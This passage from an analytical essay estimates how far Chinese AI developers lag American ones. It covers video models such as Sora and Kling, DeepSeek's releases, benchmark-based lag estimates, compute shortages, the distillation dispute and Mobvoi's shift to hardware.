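| Shengshu | at most 10½ months | start-up raising money |
| Wang Peng, Tencent Research Institute | about 13 months | works for a competitor |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | about 13 to 25 months | sells a language model; political adviser |

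Compared with the rough benchmark of 14½ months from language models, only the slower part of Zhou's range would mean a widening gap. But everyone in the table worked for a company with an interest in Chinese AI, and the start-ups had the most to gain from appearing to move quickly. Each start-up had just raised more than 100 million yuan ($14 million), according to Caixin's *Funds Pour Into Chinese AI Startups Challenging OpenAI’s Sora in Video Generation* (2024).

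In the quoted promises, neither company said how its success would be measured. Shengshu promised to reach the "effect" of Sora's current version, which it might have been able to claim with a few well-chosen clips. Aishi had further to go than its deadline suggests. Its product, PixVerse, had been out for two months and made clips of several seconds, while Sora could make a one-minute clip.

Companies with far more chips were more careful. According to the machine-written digest that accompanies Du and Guan's later article, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors on 28 February that the needs of users and customers would guide any work on video generation. Someone inside Baidu said that a product like Sora needed enormous computing power and had no clear use yet. However, Baidu's venture fund owned part of Shengshu. By July, a Sora-like product from the short-video company Kuaishou,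 rather than from either start-up, had impressed a writer for Fortune (2024) at a conference in Shanghai.

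## How the gap has moved since February 2024

Chinese companies caught up with Sora faster than they had caught up with ChatGPT. The lag in general models, such as those behind chatbots, also shrank at first. It was shortest around January 2025. Most later estimates fall between three and ten months, depending on who measures the lag and how.

### Video

OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 but did not release it to paying users until December. Kuaishou opened its video model, Kling, to users in June, and Shengshu opened Vidu in July. Aishi's PixVerse, which made much shorter clips, was already available. ByteDance followed with Seedance in 2025. Judged by when people could use a model, China was ahead by about six months.

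That test favors the Chinese companies, because Kling was usable but not necessarily as good as the clips OpenAI had selected. Outsiders could not compare the two properly until December. Even then, the version of Sora that OpenAI released made clips of up to 20 seconds, rather than the minute-long clips it had demonstrated.

By the rough benchmark from language models, the lag in video would have widened only if no Chinese developer had matched Sora by about May 2025. *After the Wave* (Xin, Zhang and Liang, 2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, concludes that Sora's head start eroded quickly once its rivals moved from demonstrations to products, and in some cases became a disadvantage. It gives no date for when a Chinese developer matched Sora, but this probably happened before May 2025.

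Digital Today reported that by May 2026, many of the top video models in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were Chinese. Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, made a more restrained claim in an interview with Global Times (2026), saying that video models such as his company's Hailuo were level or ahead in some areas.

By then OpenAI had stopped offering video generation through Sora. In September 2025 it had launched Sora 2, which added synchronised speech and sound effects, along with a social app for sharing the videos. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April. According to Xin and colleagues, people tried the app and then stopped using it. Weekly downloads fell from 1.39 million in mid-November to 326,800 by the end of the year, and users spent about 13 minutes a day on it,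 compared with roughly 90 on TikTok.

The app also cost far more than it earned. Xin and colleagues cite a Forbes estimate of more than $5 billion in operating costs since launch, against about $2.1 million in revenue. The cost estimate looks too high, since it comes to almost $30 million a day between the app's launch and the closure announcement. OpenAI at first let users generate protected characters unless the copyright owners objected, but it had to reverse that policy within three days.

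OpenAI said the reason for the closure was to concentrate its compute on next-generation models and on agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. So the shortage of compute that was supposed to hold China back in video contributed to the American leader's departure. Liu Wei, who used to lead work on Tencent's Hunyuan models (and is not the Beijing professor of the same name), told the South China Morning Post that American companies had slowed down in video because they were concentrating on language models. Liu has since co-founded Video Reverse, a start-up that sells a video model, so he has an interest in presenting the field as open. But the timing supports his explanation, and it means China's position in the rankings is partly due to an American decision to use chips for other work.

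It cannot be the whole explanation, because Google and the American start-up Runway stayed in the market. Chinese companies also had copyright trouble. According to Xin and colleagues, ByteDance had to suspend the planned worldwide release of Seedance 2.0 after disputes with Hollywood studios.

### DeepSeek and the short lag of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, brought the turning point in general models. On a score that the research firm SemiAnalysis combined from four benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May, so the lag at that level was about seven months.

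GPT-4o improved on GPT-4, so Chinese developers must have reached the original GPT-4 level by December 2024 at the latest. Their lag at that level was therefore at most 21 months, and it may have been much shorter. On the more pessimistic reading of Zhou Hongyi's forecast, they would not have reached that level until August 2025.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had previewed its own first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI then said that China had gone from six to nine months behind "in everything" to about three months behind in "some of the core technologies". He thought it was ahead in others, such as infrastructure software. The Standard reported his remarks and said that 01.AI would now concentrate on applications. Lee was no longer selling a rival to the best models,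 but good Chinese models helped his business.

### The warnings of January 2026

A year later, several leading Chinese developers were much less optimistic. Tang Jie of Zhipu said at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that the gap "might still be widening". According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he gave as his reason that American models are mostly closed, whereas Chinese companies publish theirs. He said that success among open models made Chinese developers feel good, but the gap had not narrowed as they imagined.

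Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". Both forecasts are about whether a Chinese company will lead, and a low probability of that doesn't mean the gap is widening, since China could stay exactly three months behind and never lead.

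Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, which might explain why they stressed hardware so much. But Zhipu had just gone public, which gave Tang a reason to sound confident. Li Zhifei had been in a similar position in 2024.

In March 2026, Lee told the Financial Times that the gap had been about three months when DeepSeek's model came out and was perhaps 12 now that Google's Gemini had taken the lead. He expected it to keep narrowing and widening around a midpoint of about six months. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek had described the same pattern in 2024.

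### What the estimates measure

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They can be used to estimate how far China lags the United States because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones are American. If a Chinese company has a closed model better than the best open-weight ones, China's lag is shorter than these estimates.

The usual method, as Dborin explains in *Prediction*, is to take the score of today's best open model and find when closed models first reached it. A new American release does not change this lag on the day it appears. The lag grows as time passes and drops when a better open model comes out. Lee's estimate jumped from three months to 12 after Gemini, so it must be something else, probably a guess at how long catching up would take. So far the guess looks too high. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open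 models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, matched DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro on one set of scores, which put the lag at five months.

The figures also depend on what the tests cover. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute measures cybersecurity skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

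| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
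| AISI, July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The most revealing difference is that the lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can see the questions only in public benchmarks, and can train towards them, deliberately or not. This difference supports Liu Wei's complaint that Chinese models score similarly to American ones but are less useful in practice. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity than in general, possibly because developers of open models tune them less for that kind of work.

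Only estimates that repeat the same test can show a trend. On Epoch's general index, the average lag rose from three months to four, but the difference in points rose only from about 7 to 8. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, gives the margin of error on the later points figure as 7 to 11 points, so the change may be noise. AISI's comparison shows the lag in cybersecurity narrowing. The 17-benchmark study found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so by that measure it has since grown. Together, these results show no steady movement in either direction.

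Dborin predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Such an exact date could be justified only if the lag were shrinking steadily, and neither Epoch's index nor the 17-benchmark study shows that it is.

User votes are more favourable to the Chinese models. Arena (2026), a site where people choose between the answers of two models, reported in May that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one had shrunk from 278 points to 29 in three years. On Arena's chess-style rating scale, users would have preferred the American model about 83% of the time at the start and 54% at the end. But Arena measures the difference between models on a given day, not how far behind in time the Chinese model is, and a small difference in votes can hide a larger one on hard problems that few users ask about.

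All these estimates leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch inferred that the real lag may therefore exceed four months. Chinese laboratories have unreleased work too, but those with less compute and an open-weight strategy probably hold back less. Tang's warning about closed models makes more sense if he meant unreleased American models. The hidden part of the lag grows only if American companies hold back their best models for longer than before, which outsiders can't measure well.

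### The reasons of 2024, two years on

China is still short of chips. In January 2026 Lin estimated the American advantage in compute at ten to a hundred times, while Xu Bing had put it at roughly ten times in 2024. Both figures are guesses, but they don't suggest that China was catching up in chips. Lin added that serving customers took up the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others could put a huge amount into next-generation research. Yao considered electricity a Chinese strength but saw chip production, especially lithography, as the main bottleneck.

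Yet the lag is much shorter than a shortage of this size would suggest. In the earlier simple model, with compute growing fourfold a year on both sides, a tenfold advantage gives a lag of 20 months and a hundredfold advantage gives 40. Lags of three to ten months correspond to an advantage of only about 1.4 to 3.2 times. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noticed the same mismatch in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). As 4o4 AI quotes him, it was "surprising that the top closed models did not show a growing capability margin" given the differences in compute. He still thinks closed models are more robust and more generally useful, and that American companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users.

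Greater efficiency explains part of the mismatch. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the journalist Lily Yu that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another to how well the models used data. In the simple model, that handicap alone puts Chinese developers a year behind. DeepSeek was already reducing it. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, and DeepSeek's V2 model used a new form of it that needed only 5–13% of the usual memory.

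This was original work from China, and according to Liang the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned from abroad. The team is a good counterexample to the idea that China's best researchers had all left, though one strong team is weak evidence about the country as a whole. Yan of MiniMax still called talent the industry's biggest barrier.

Liang himself did not think DeepSeek had disproved the argument about research culture. He told Yu that the real gap was "the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years that people often said China was behind. He said that DeepSeek was held back by the bans on advanced chips, not by money, and that Chinese companies in general lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation.

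Two years later Liu Wei made nearly the same complaint, saying that China lacked "paradigm innovation" and that its companies were copying either DeepSeek or the Americans. Yao observed that Chinese researchers could work out a method within months once someone had proved it, but hesitated to take up problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knew whether a solution existed. Because people described the weakness in the same way in 2024 and 2026, the gap looks more like a fixed delay than a growing one. Liu did expect the gap to grow, from at least three months in May 2026 to perhaps six within the year. But he was thinking of the possible release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and one more jump would not in itself be a trend.

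Lee told the Financial Times that catching up in AI is like making the second moon landing, which was much easier because people knew the first had happened. He described Chinese companies as a "study group" whose members publish their models and learn from each other's, partly because none of them can afford losses like OpenAI's. An advance by one company therefore helps the others catch up. American companies also learn from the published models, and Lee said all of them had studied DeepSeek's.

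### The dispute over distillation

Followers can also learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This is cheaper than discovering everything from scratch. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to train R1, and then said it had taken steps to prevent the practice.

It is hard to tell how much distillation explains Chinese progress. Eleanor Olcott, who interviewed Lee for the Financial Times, set the accusation of theft aside because it seemed impossible to prove. Lee named distillation as one possible explanation, along with reverse engineering and working out the principles independently. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since OpenAI looks better if DeepSeek's results were borrowed, and Lee's company builds its products on open models.

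DeepSeek's changes to its models' design suggest that distillation doesn't explain everything, because a developer cannot copy a new attention mechanism from another model's answers. But distillation would help explain why Chinese models do better on familiar benchmarks than on private ones. It may also hurt Chinese companies in the long term. A former ByteDance researcher argued that relying on it keeps them from building their own sources of training data, according to traeai's *#509.前字节研究员深度访谈* (2026), a machine-written summary of a podcast.

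If distillation is important in keeping the lag short, the lag could lengthen quickly. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer has not released, and American companies could keep their best systems to themselves or find a reliable way to block distillation.

### Li and Mobvoi after the listing

Li's own company, Mobvoi, has largely moved away from the race he was talking about. In its annual report for 2025, Mobvoi lists products ranging from smartwatches and a voice-over tool to TicNote, a range of AI recording devices, but not its language model, Sequence Monkey. It does not announce there that it has stopped developing the model. That year it spent HK$49.4 million (about $6 million) from its share sale on a "multi-modal large language model", and it planned to spend the remaining HK$33.4 million by the end of 2026.

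Mobvoi's strategy is now "AI Agent + Hardware-Software Integration". Devices brought in 53.9% of revenue in 2025, and research and development spending fell to RMB77.7 million, half the 2023 figure. Software revenue fell by more than a third. Mobvoi blamed the drop on competition in China and the rapid improvement of language models, which led some business customers to delay purchases. The progress that kept China's lag behind the US short therefore seems to have hurt one of the country's smaller developers.

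Mobvoi's results worsened in the first half of 2026. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue fell 56% from a year earlier, to RMB78.7 million, and that the company's loss grew from RMB2.9 million to RMB49.6 million. Mobvoi, which by then had about 138 employees, told investors that its older dubbing and digital-presenter tools had gradually lost their competitive advantage and that it had deliberately cut them back. It is putting its resources into TicNote and CodeBanana, a platform launched in April 2026 where employees and AI agents work on shared projects.

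Li remains chairman and chief executive of Mobvoi. His statement to shareholders for 2025 is about agents, devices and running the company itself with AI. He does not mention the gap between China and the United States there, and he does not seem to have returned to the subject in public.
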